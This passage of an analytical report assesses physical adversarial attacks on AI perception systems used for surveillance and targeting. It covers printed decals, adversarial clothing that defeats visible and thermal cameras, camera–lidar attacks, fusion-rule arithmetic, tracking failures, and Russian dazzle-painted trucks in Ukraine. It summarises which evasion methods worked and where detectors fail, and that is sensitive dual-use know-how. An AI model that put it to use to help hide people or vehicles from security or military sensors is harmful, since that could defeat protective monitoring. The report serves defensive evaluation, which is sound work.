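In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera set out to separate the effect of a pattern from that of the object carrying it. They used computer-generated aerial images, in which they could control the viewing angle and altitude exactly. The test set contained 2,534 views of three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups, none of which they had used to compute the patterns. As a control, they used an ordinary cargo marking the same size as the adversarial pattern.

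The researchers counted a failure only if the detector had found the vehicle when nothing was attached to it. They subtracted the failure rate for the harmless marking from the rate for the adversarial pattern. The table gives the results for a pattern restricted to colours their printer could reproduce.

| Detector | Vehicles lost with the adversarial pattern | Vehicles lost with the harmless marking | Difference in percentage points |
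|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (attacker has full knowledge) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded figures. On FCOS and YOLOv8n, about nine-tenths of the attack's apparent effect came from putting an object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. The share was about two-thirds on RetinaNet and a little under two-fifths on Faster R-CNN. Without the control, FCOS would have looked like the most vulnerable of the four, even though the pattern itself had almost no effect on it.

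The same pattern worked much better against segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model that the attacker knew fully, lost 12.7% of vehicles to the pattern and 0.1% to the harmless marking. DeepLabv3 lost 77% and 17%, but it had found only 27% of the vehicles in the first place. The small differences for the detectors therefore do not show that the pattern was harmless to every kind of model.

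A harmless object can even help a model. SegFormer-B0 often failed to mark all of the box truck's large blank body. A plain grey square on the roof improved the match between the model's output and the real vehicle in 96% of views, presumably because it gave the model something to recognise. Trials therefore need a plain object as a control, because comparison with the bare vehicle alone can understate as well as overstate how much a pattern suppresses detection.

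As in the desert, height and angle affected the pattern's success. In views from almost directly overhead, its success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all altitudes, the rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The harmless marking had almost no effect at any height or angle, so the declines occurred because the pattern itself became less effective.

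Limiting the attack pattern to printable colours did not reliably weaken it, even though the printer's colours were about 46% less saturated than the standard set that researchers often assume. Over repeated runs, the limit strengthened the attack on three of six conventional segmentation models and weakened it on two of the four detectors. Making the pattern look ordinary weakened the attack more. In a separate comparison on SegFormer-B0, success fell from 4.2% for an unrestricted pattern to 0.1% for one that had to use printable colours and resemble a cargo marking.

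Shrestha and colleagues also computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, and each pattern defeated SegFormer-B0 in its own image, even under the printing restrictions. A single printable pattern meant for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded in 42% of the same images. A demonstration picture in which a whole vehicle vanishes may therefore show a pattern that works only in that picture.

For the physical test, the team took 24 pairs of photographs of two die-cast model vehicles, with and without the printed pattern on them. A small model photographed from nearby fills as much of the image as a real vehicle seen from far above, so the team could convert each distance into an equivalent altitude. In the 21 pairs within the simulation's altitude range, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the pattern.

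With zero failures in 21 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence. The simulation gave 12.1% for views from almost overhead, so the photographs are consistent with both a pattern that has no effect in print and one that works as well as it did in simulation. The 13.3% limit is too low if photographs from the same camera position tend to give the same result. The 21 pairs came from only seven positions, and treating those as seven attempts would raise the limit to about 35%.

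The only success, in which the vehicle's score dropped from 0.57 to 0.36, came from a pair taken at closer range than the simulation covered. It fits the general pattern of stronger effects at short range, but one success is too little evidence to estimate a success rate. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors, because the test did not include a long path through the air, a moving aircraft or a full-size vehicle surface.

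### People, clothing and baggage

Cameras at doors and fences are much closer to their targets than drones are. In their review of earlier work, Shrestha and colleagues report that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch in 2019 that hid a person from a ground-level detector. Two groups put such patterns on clothing in 2020, and one of them modelled how cloth deforms so that the pattern would still work when the wearer moved.

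Those garments targeted detectors that are now obsolete, and similar shirts had no visible effect on the current models that Liang, Luo and Yuan tested. A printed garment is therefore likely to lose much of its effect when the defender changes the detector, until the opponent can compute and print another. Defenders can update software faster than opponents can replace clothing, which favours a defender who updates often and does not announce the version in use.

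Distance also reduces how much detail a camera captures from an adversarial pattern. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view covers a strip 10 metres wide at a distance of 5 metres, so a printed panel 40 centimetres wide spans about 77 pixels. At 50 metres the same panel spans fewer than 8 pixels, or fewer than 3 if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide for the detector. At that size, hardly any of the pattern's detail can reach the detector, but the person also appears small, so the detector will miss more people even without an attack. Tests of adversarial clothing are therefore most useful at entrances and in corridors, while the far end of a perimeter needs a test of ordinary detection first.

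The camera also changes the pattern, because each model applies its own colour correction, sharpening and compression before the detector receives the image. Woo and Lee cite 2024 work by Wei and colleagues, who found that differences between cameras can strongly affect whether a printed pattern works on a person detector. An attacker who has tested a shirt with a phone can't be sure that it will work on a security camera. But Wei and colleagues studied those differences to design attacks that work on any camera, so a mixture of camera models hinders attackers but isn't a dependable defence.

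Baggage screening needs its own trial, because the failure of attacks on drone footage does not show that a checkpoint is safe. An X-ray image shows how strongly a bag's contents absorb the rays, so ink has almost no effect and an attacker has to rely on an object's shape and material. *X-Adv* (2023) studied this kind of attack, using 3D-printed objects against detectors of prohibited items. A scanner also keeps the distance and the source of illumination nearly constant, which removes much of the variation that weakens adversarial patterns outdoors. As a control, the trial should include harmless objects of the same size and material as the adversarial ones.

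### From missed frames to a lost track

The estimate by Zhang and colleagues of one detection every 3.3 seconds, mentioned earlier, is for video at 30 frames a second in which the detector misses the vehicle in 99% of frames:

$$\frac{1}{(1-0.99)\times 30}\approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

If a detector has a 1% chance of detecting a vehicle in each frame and runs at 30 frames per second, it takes an average of 3.3 seconds to detect the vehicle. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle covers about 46 metres in that time. The chance of no detection is about 5% over ten seconds and about 1 in 70 million over a minute. These figures assume that errors in different frames are independent.

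Even if detections in different frames are independent, whether the system tracks the vehicle depends on the tracker. Many trackers ignore isolated detections, because a single box is often a false alarm. Suppose a tracker checks the video one second at a time and starts a track only if it finds at least three detections among the 30 frames. With a 1% chance of detection per frame, this happens about once every five minutes, in which time the vehicle travels about four kilometres. A tracker that checked longer stretches of video would do better but would also turn more false alarms into tracks.

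In real video, errors tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike. In the photographs by Shrestha and colleagues, the pattern lowered the detector's confidence by about 0.01 at most at six of the seven camera positions, but by an average of 0.15 at the seventh. In video, a viewpoint like the seventh could last for many seconds.

A detector that reports the vehicle in 180 of the 18,000 frames in a ten-minute recording has a miss rate of 99%, whether the misses are independent or clustered. If they are independent, the detections are scattered through the recording and the longest gap between them is typically about 20 seconds. If they are clustered, all 180 detections might come together as the vehicle turns a corner and shows a side without the pattern, so that the system detects it for six seconds and misses it for the other 9 minutes and 54 seconds.

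Clustering can sometimes help the defender. A run of 180 detections would start a track immediately, while scattered detections might start only one or two brief tracks in the whole recording. But the track ends soon after the detections stop. The example rule given earlier raises an alert when a vehicle stays inside a marked zone for more than ten seconds. Under that rule, six seconds of detection would produce no alert unless the tracker kept the track open for several more seconds. A rule that sends every confirmed track to a reviewer would catch the vehicle, but it would also create many more alerts to check.

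A trial should record how long the system takes to start a track, the length of the longest gap and how many complete passes end without an alert. The number of independent vehicles, routes and viewpoints matters more than the number of frames. Repeated views of one parked vehicle are not separate tests, so Shrestha and colleagues calculate their uncertainty over vehicles. A circling drone helps to break up long runs of misses because its viewing angle keeps changing, whereas a fixed camera gets a new angle only when the vehicle turns.

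An attacker can also disrupt tracking without hiding the target from the detector. Woo and Lee describe a 2024 study by Long and colleagues, who extended printed-pattern attacks to systems that track several objects. Their attack disrupted both the detections and the links that preserve each object's identity from frame to frame. If a tracker gives a vehicle a new identity every four seconds, a timer attached to that identity never reaches ten seconds, even if the vehicle is detected in every frame. Such a system would score perfectly on a test that counts only detections. One remedy is to time how long the zone has been occupied by any vehicle, regardless of identity. This works on a quiet perimeter road, but a busy one is almost never empty, so the alert would sound almost constantly.

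## Experiments and cases with several sensors

An adversarial pattern works by changing the colours that a camera records. A radar measures how strongly an object reflects radio waves, a thermal camera measures the heat it gives off, and a microphone picks up the sound of its engine. Ink has little or no effect on these measurements, so a truck that a camera-based detector misses may still appear on radar or be heard. This is the argument for layered sensing, which uses several sensors and checks that fail for different reasons.

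Zhang and colleagues built their military scenario on this argument. A camera, an imaging radar and a system that intercepts communications all search for the same target, and a printed pattern would not fool the radar or the intercept system. They also state that adversarial attacks are limited to one type of sensor at a time. That was already out of date when RAND published the report in 2022, because Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, had made an object that both camera and lidar (laser scanner) detectors missed.

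### Fusion rules and their arithmetic

Suppose a camera, a radar and a thermal sensor watch the same road. Each misses 10% of hostile vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of other vehicles. Their errors are independent, so when one sensor misses a hostile vehicle, each of the other two still has a 10% chance of missing it.

The results depend on the fusion rule. If any one sensor may raise the alarm, the system misses a hostile vehicle only when all three do, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. But each sensor also contributes its own false alarms, so their rate rises to about 3%. If two sensors must agree, the system misses a vehicle whenever at least two of them miss it. With *m* as the miss rate of one sensor, the chance of that is:

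$$3m^{2}(1-m)+m^{3}=3(0.1)^{2}(0.9)+(0.1)^{3}=2.8\%$$

The same formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. The table adds two less favourable situations.

| Situation | Any one sensor: missed | Any one sensor: false alarms | Two must agree: missed | Two must agree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Opponent blinds the camera | 1.0% | 2.0% | 19% | 0.01% |
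| A tenth of each sensor's misses share a cause | 1.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 0.03% |

In the earlier example, 100,000 vehicles pass in a day and 10 are hostile. One sensor of this quality would miss one hostile vehicle a day and produce about 1,000 false alerts. The any-one rule would miss one every hundred days, but its 2,970 false alerts would take nearly 25 hours to review at thirty seconds each. If two sensors must agree, the system has fewer misses and fewer false alerts than the single sensor. It misses a hostile vehicle about every four days, and reviewing all its alerts takes only 20 minutes a day.

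That advantage disappears when an opponent blinds the camera. The radar and the thermal sensor must then both detect the vehicle, and the system misses almost two hostile vehicles a day, more than a single working sensor would. A system that could detect the blinding could switch to accepting an alarm from either remaining sensor, which would reduce misses to 1%. Mud on the lens might trigger such a switch, but an adversarial pattern probably would not, because the camera still delivers a sharp picture.

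The last row of the table describes common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. A hill that hides the road from all three sensors would have this effect. If β is the share of each sensor's misses that affects all of them, the any-one rule misses approximately:

$$0.1\beta+\big[0.1(1-\beta)\big]^{3}$$

With β = 0.1, the result is 1.07%, about eleven times the figure for independent sensors. Adding a fourth sensor with the same shared weakness would lower it only to 1.01%, while halving the shared part would lower it to about 0.6%. Once a system has three sensors, identifying their shared weaknesses is therefore likely to achieve more than buying a fourth.

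False alarms can also share a cause. A large animal is warm, solid and moving, so it may trigger all three sensors. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms had a shared cause like this, the rule that two sensors must agree would produce about 120 false alerts a day instead of 30.

Separate miss rates do not show whether sensors fail independently. If two sensors each miss 10 out of 100 trial vehicles and their failures are independent, they should have about one missed vehicle in common. If they have five in common, they almost certainly share a weakness. A trial therefore has to record which vehicles each sensor missed as well as how many.

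### Attacks on radar, audio and thermal sensors

Other sensors have weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues tested one in a simulation of synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from radar echoes collected along a flight path. They trained a detector on public radar images of ten types of military vehicle, set into images of wider landscapes, and it reached an mAP of 57. They then simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that return radar waves strongly and appear as bright spots. Adding these reflections to the vehicles lowered the mAP to 32. Scattering them at random left it at 57, so clutter elsewhere in the scene did not cause the drop.

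Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its mAP to 56. The reflectors also make an area conspicuous, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a defender would check it with a second sensor, such as a camera, or ask a person to review the image.

The experiment was a simulation and used no real radar. The fall in mAP does not show how many vehicles the detector missed altogether. Retraining worked against the same reflector that the researchers had used in the training images, but they did not test reflectors large enough to hide a whole vehicle, which they expect could obscure the scene from the radar.

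For the intercepted communications, the RAND team tested software that identifies speakers by their voices. On recordings in Mandarin Chinese, it named the right speaker 82% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 70% with a computed adversarial signal, 56% with plain static and 32% with another simple change to the recording. Because static also occurs naturally on radio links, this third layer would be unreliable in some conditions even if nobody attacked its AI model.

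*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing designed to mislead YOLOv9 in thermal images. Outdoors, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary clothing and 23% for garments with the same material placed at random, so most of the effect came from the computed arrangement. Indoors, the corresponding rates were 80%, 7% and 27%. A guard force that relies on its thermal camera when its visible-light camera fails needs to test the thermal camera separately.

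### Attacks on visible and thermal cameras together

Under the any-one rule, an opponent must defeat both sensors at the same moment. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, described an early attempt to do this with a single patch. They reported a success rate of over 80% against several detectors and also demonstrated the patch physically.

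*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger physical test, of clothing intended to hide the wearer from both visible-light and thermal cameras. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. In tests on a computer, the clothing succeeded in 99.6% of cases on average. In the physical test, five volunteers wore it indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at 2 to 15 metres from a phone camera and a thermal camera. The team took 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos and counted the detector as having failed when it gave the person no well-placed box with a score of at least 0.6.

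Three of the detectors fuse the two images, either at the start, midway through the network or at the final predictions. The other two each use one camera.

| Detector | Missed in ordinary clothing | Missed in random-pattern clothing | Missed in adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Mid-level fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
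| Visible camera only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so covering the person does not explain the result. All three fused detectors missed more people than either single-camera detector, both in adversarial clothing and in ordinary clothes. However, the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that fusion caused the extra misses.

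The two single-camera detectors could also form a layered system with the any-one rule, which would miss a person only when both detectors failed on the same pair of images. If both ran on the same pairs, their separate miss rates imply that this happened in at least 26% and at most 61% of them, or in 39% if the failures were independent. A 61% miss rate would be no worse than using the better camera alone, but even 26% is far above the 0.1% in the worked example.

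In digital tests, clothing patterns computed on one of the fused detectors succeeded against the pair of separate detectors in at most 1% of cases. This protection failed when the attack was also designed for the separate pair. A pattern that Zhu and colleagues computed against all the designs together succeeded 96% of the time against the separate pair, and between 76% and 99% of the time against four detectors not used to make it.

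They also retested the 2023 patch. In their physical trial, the detectors missed 21% to 33% of the people holding it, only 11 to 18 percentage points more than when people wore ordinary clothing. This result is not directly comparable with the 2023 one, because the detectors differed and the 2026 trial filmed people from every side. According to Zhu and colleagues, the older patch works only within a narrow range of viewing angles. Cameras on two sides of an entrance would have had a good chance of detecting someone holding it, but the newer clothing was designed to work from all sides.

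*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing with patterns that stay hidden until the wearer activates them, then appear within 50 seconds. In examples from rooms, a shopping mall and a street, the system then missed the wearer in both visible and infrared images but detected the people nearby. Someone could therefore pass a guard's inspection at a gate in ordinary-looking clothes and activate the pattern later.

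### Attacks on cameras and lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and records an object's shape as a cloud of points. Colour alone barely affects those points, so a printed pattern has little effect on lidar. Shape affects both lidar and cameras, and Cao and colleagues used this to attack both sensors with one object. They assumed the attacker fully knew the perception software in a self-driving car. They wanted the car to miss an obstacle on the road, which is different from hiding a person or a vehicle from a guard post.

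In 100 recorded driving scenes, both models in each of four camera and lidar pairs missed the computer-generated objects at least 91% of the time. No voting rule could have recovered these objects, because neither sensor reported anything. In a test with one object and one pair of models, random shape changes of a similar size caused both models to miss the object in only 8% of scenes.

The physical evidence is narrower. A road test supports an attack on lidar, but only a miniature laboratory test supports a physical attack on both the camera and lidar. On the road, the lidar model missed a 3D-printed cube in 107 of 108 frames, although it had detected an ordinary cube of the same size in 84 of 99. The team then lost access to the vehicle and tested the two sensors together in a laboratory, using a miniature road and a traffic cone at less than one-sixth of full size. Both sensors missed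 the adversarial cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system had detected a normal cone at 19.

According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a 2024 study used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar. The three sensors work on different principles, but the object's shape affects what each of them receives. An assessor therefore has to identify which properties of a target an opponent can change and how many sensors each change would affect. Against this kind of attack, a microphone would add more protection than another sensor that depends on shape.

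An opponent can also try to make two sensors report something that does not exist. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes sending false signals to a camera and a lidar at the same time, so that the fusion software finds that their readings agree. The attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases in simulation. The researchers have not built the hardware, and they acknowledge that the simulation does not fully capture sensor noise, weather and timing errors. If the attack worked outdoors, the two-must-agree rule would stop only decoys that affect a single sensor.

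### Fusion models that depend on the camera

In many newer systems, a neural network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor, instead of following an explicit voting rule. This can improve accuracy in ordinary conditions but makes it hard to see what happens when one sensor fails. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of five models that combine a camera with radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. The researchers altered recorded driving data from one sensor at a time, using blur and lens distortion for the camera and missing, false or misplaced points for the radar. None of these changes required access to the model.

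Strong blur cut the mAP of the two object detectors by about a quarter, from 47 to 35 and from 36 to 27. Removing 70% of the radar points cut mAP by only about 3%, from 57.5 to 55.9 and from 38.0 to 37.0. The starting scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the change within each test is meaningful. Blur also did more harm to the models that estimate distance. It multiplied their average error by roughly two to five, while the loss of radar points raised it by 2% to 4%.

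The camera result may be worse than it looks. Each detector scored nearly the same under all eight kinds of blur and distortion at their strongest settings, about 35 to 37 for one detector and 27 to 29 for the other. The researchers altered only the images from the front camera, but the cars that collected the data carried six cameras. If the scores cover all directions, much of the remaining score may come from the five unaltered cameras, and the models may have missed most of the objects in front of the car.

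Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the order of processing. Object detectors of this type commonly use the camera to propose where objects are, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar points, but it also discards genuine returns from objects the camera missed. In the worked example, a system with this design would miss every vehicle once the opponent blinded the camera, even if the radar recorded them all.

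The experiment does not show that radar is hard to attack, because the simulation thinned out the radar data in general, while a real opponent would try to remove the returns from one particular vehicle. The radar in these cars also produces few points, and a ground radar at a fixed site may contribute much more. Only a test of that system can establish how much, and one simple test is to cover the camera, drive a vehicle past and see whether the system still raises an alert.

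A poor second sensor can also make the fused result worse. *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) describes how a degraded image can add noise when a model fuses visible and thermal data. In *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026), a detector trained on clean pairs of images lost accuracy under simulated sensor faults, and the size of the loss depended on the type of fault. The proposed remedy gives the unreliable image less weight. Restoring the image with generative software instead may add invented structures that mislead the detector.

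This remedy works only if the system can recognise the unreliable sensor. Blur and noise leave visible traces, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, an attacked sensor may give wrong results with high confidence. They suggest comparing the sensors, for example by checking whether the camera and the radar place an object at the same distance. Dela Cruz and colleagues similarly recommend treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning, but neither paper tests its proposal.

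Disagreement between sensors is an imperfect warning for two reasons. In the worked example, the sensors disagree about roughly 3% of harmless vehicles because each one makes occasional errors, so an alert for every disagreement would bring back the 25 hours of daily review. Clothing that defeats both cameras also produces no disagreement, so it would not trigger an alert.

Shared timing is another possible common cause. Fusion software has to match measurements taken at the same moment, and if one arrives late, the system may combine a vehicle's present position on one sensor with its past position on another. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that in DejaVu, a 2025 study of this weakness, delaying lidar data by one frame cut a fused detector's mAP by 88.5%, and delaying camera data by three frames cut a standard tracking score by 73%. DejaVu was a digital attack, but a faulty clock or an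 overloaded network might cause similar delays. Inspecting each sensor separately would not reveal the fault, because it lies in the timing between them.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, and nobody had attacked any of them. Zhang and colleagues use the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report on the case to show how a system with several sensors can fail.

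The camera did not detect the pedestrian until two seconds before the impact, but the system had registered an object earlier. In the last 5.6 seconds, it changed its classification of her at least six times. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions and tracked her as a new object. Whenever it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. By the time it identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

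RAND's analysis suggests that the software relied on whichever sensor supplied a detection at that moment, rather than combining the sensors. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote might have failed too. Unusual objects may be a shared cause of misses, in the terms of the worked example, because an object that is unusual for one classifier may be unusual for the others, especially if their training examples were similar.

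The sequence of events also suggests a fault after detection. The system had registered something in the road for more than five seconds, but it lost the object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions, and the NTSB reported that the updated system would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar design for military systems, in which the software keeps a list of known objects and tries to match each new detection to one of them, whatever its current class.

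A surveillance system whose alert timer restarts whenever an object's class changes can fail in the same way as one whose tracker keeps assigning new identities. More sensors would not help, because all their detections go through the same timer. Testing the system through to the alert stage with an ambiguous object, such as a person pushing a loaded cart, would reveal the problem.

### Acoustic networks and the costs of layering

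Ukraine uses networks of microphones to track attack drones by the sound of their engines. The microphones work in darkness, and paint on a drone does not affect them. Each microphone covers only a small area, so a network needs many of them. Because they share the same weaknesses, they do not compensate for each other as different types of sensor do.

Suppose a drone passes five microphones, each with a 60% chance of detecting it. If their failures are independent, all five miss it about 1% of the time. If strong wind also prevents all five from detecting anything 5% of the time, the network misses about 6% of drones, and placing more microphones along the same route can't bring that figure below 5%. Adding a radar or thermal camera could, because wind affects them much less.

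Layering also has running costs. Under the any-one rule in the worked example, reviewers would need more than three eight-hour shifts a day, compared with about one for a single sensor. Over several years, reviewers' salaries could exceed the price of the equipment. Requiring two sensors to agree removes most of that cost but makes the system more dependent on maintenance. If each sensor is out of service 5% of the time, all three are working only 86% of the time. When one is down, the other two must both detect the vehicle, and when two are down, the system can't raise an alert at all. These outages double misses from 2.8% to 5.7%. Under the any-one rule, misses rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is still low. These figures assume that nobody changes the rule when a sensor fails.

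Paired cameras also need regular alignment, because a fusion model that matches the wrong parts of two images can lose accuracy even when both cameras work properly. Their alignment needs checking again after a storm, a repair or a software update.

Sensors on one mast often share a power supply, a network connection and a computer. If that shared equipment fails 1% of the time, the system misses at least 1% of vehicles, ten times as many as the any-one rule would miss with independent sensors. A power cut is easy to notice because every screen goes dark. A faulty update to the fusion software is more dangerous because the sensors keep working and the operator sees only an absence of alerts. A separate alarm that bypasses the fusion software and runs directly from one sensor would reduce this risk, but the operator would also receive that sensor's false alarms.

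## Observations from the war in Ukraine and other military use

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white stripes appeared on social media. The stripes make a truck easier for a person to see, so the units that painted them were presumably trying to confuse software. Reports from the war can show whether opponents try to fool detectors, which no trial can establish, but they contain much less evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

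### The striped trucks of 2026

Khomenko reports in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express described a striped KamAZ truck on 30 May. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels. The style resembles the "dazzle" paint that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope.

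*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, cites a Russian blogger who wrote that the zebra paint was a defence against the Hornet, a US-made attack drone. Ukraine has used the Hornet since the spring of 2026 in a campaign against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Each drone reportedly costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. The operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself.

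The paint could matter at two points in that sequence. Newdick assumes that the aim is to avoid detection while the software searches. If the software does not flag a truck, the operator may never look at it. The Russian blogger refers instead to the final approach, when the operator has already chosen the truck and the drone may only need to follow that part of the image, whatever it shows. Strong stripes might make it easier to follow. Public accounts of the Hornet are too general to show whether it works this way.

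Two independent experts told RFE/RL that the paint might work during the search. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, said that patterns missing from a detector's training images would affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, calling the painted trucks "out of distribution". In effect, the opponent deliberately causes a distribution shift by painting the trucks.

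Ukrainian analysts were more sceptical. According to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, they objected that dazzle paint worked against optical rangefinders, on large ships at long distances, and that machine vision works on entirely different principles. Their objection is a good reason not to infer anything from the naval precedent, but it does not refute De Cubber and Humphreys' argument, which depends only on the truck looking unlike the training images.

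A more serious objection concerns the type of sensor. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI added that the outcome depends on how the drone combines its thermal and ordinary cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. A thermal camera would help the drone much less if its fusion model used the ordinary camera to propose where objects are. One of the Russian bloggers also doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms, and his view deserves some weight because he had no obvious reason to play down his own side's countermeasure.

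Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work for only a short time. The developers would need thousands of images of painted trucks to retrain the detector, after which Russian units could change the pattern and the developers would have to retrain it again. RFE/RL suggests that units may already be changing patterns, because the swirling design appeared in more recent pictures than the stripes. But Newdick had seen both designs by 1 June, so different units could equally have painted them at about the same time.

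Developers may not have to wait for thousands of photographs. Newdick notes that they can train models quickly on simulated scenes, and they could render the same truck in many random paint schemes so that the detector learns to rely less on colour. He adds that it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of new patterns.

Retraining can also create false alarms. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle. De Cubber similarly says that a detector trained to find military buses should not also flag school buses. These errors would be especially dangerous here because the Hornets look for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. However, nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so Newdick thinks a drone could be trained to search for the stripes themselves.

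A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting. He declined to give specifics, but said that a human always authorises a strike. In an article from *The Economist* that Infobae published in Spanish, Brave1 claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. Brave1 has an interest in saying so and published nothing that would let others check the claim. None of these reports identifies a truck that escaped a drone because of its paint.

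### Tyres on aircraft and patterns on drones

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres broke up the aircraft's infrared outline, which could confuse missiles that compare their sensor images with stored ones. Around that time, Ukraine was receiving Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which have infrared imaging seekers. Tyres may therefore affect a thermal sensor in a way that ordinary paint does not.

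In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her remark supports only the narrower claim that tyres cause trouble for some models. She gave no failure rate and did not say that any missile had missed an aircraft because of the tyres.

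Moore was mainly concerned with the speed of retraining. If a military took six months to teach its model about tyres, she argued, the opponent could put something else on the wings the next day. The six months was hypothetical, and developers have worked much faster. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the US military's Project Maven, says that American teams retrained their algorithms overnight in early 2022 to find Russian tanks in Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she adds that the teams first had to gather more satellite images, and that they had a long column of tanks near Kyiv to train on. A few aircraft with an unusual covering would provide far fewer examples.

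Some Russian drones now carry dazzle patterns too. *The Economist* presumes that the patterns are meant to make the drones harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. Paint could work better on drones than on the trucks, since an interceptor has only seconds to find a small, fast target, but the article reports no test or combat results.

### Unfamiliar paint, computed patterns and decoys

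Press reports often discuss the striped trucks together with adversarial patterns from laboratories. *The Economist*, for example, mentions a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 2017, whose shell caused a computer to classify it as a rifle. The researchers computed the shell's pattern to produce that error. A soldier who paints stripes on a truck needs no model or computer, but cannot know in advance whether the stripes will lower the detector's score, raise it or leave it unchanged.

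None of the reports on the trucks, aircraft or drones describes a pattern computed to defeat a detector, and Newdick calls the truck paint "extemporized". Appearance alone cannot rule out a computed pattern, since Fraunhofer's experiments showed that one can resemble ordinary camouflage. Still, the simplest explanation for two different designs within days is that units were improvising.

Training a detector on many paint schemes is a reasonable defence against unfamiliar paint, because the opponent is guessing what will fool the detector. It is weaker against an opponent who can compute a new pattern for the retrained model. A risk assessment that cites the striped trucks as proof of computed attacks would exaggerate what opponents have shown they can do, and might lead the buyer to pay for the wrong defence.

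Russian forces have also used visual decoys. At Engels-2, they painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac beside the real aircraft. At a naval base, they painted the outline of a submarine and added a false sail, the tower on top of the hull. Both were probably meant to draw missiles away from real targets, according to The War Zone.

Public evidence from the war shows that forces use unfamiliar coverings and decoys, but it includes no measurements of how either affects an image detector. These accounts also include no confirmed combat use of a computed pattern.

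### Decoy drones and their cost

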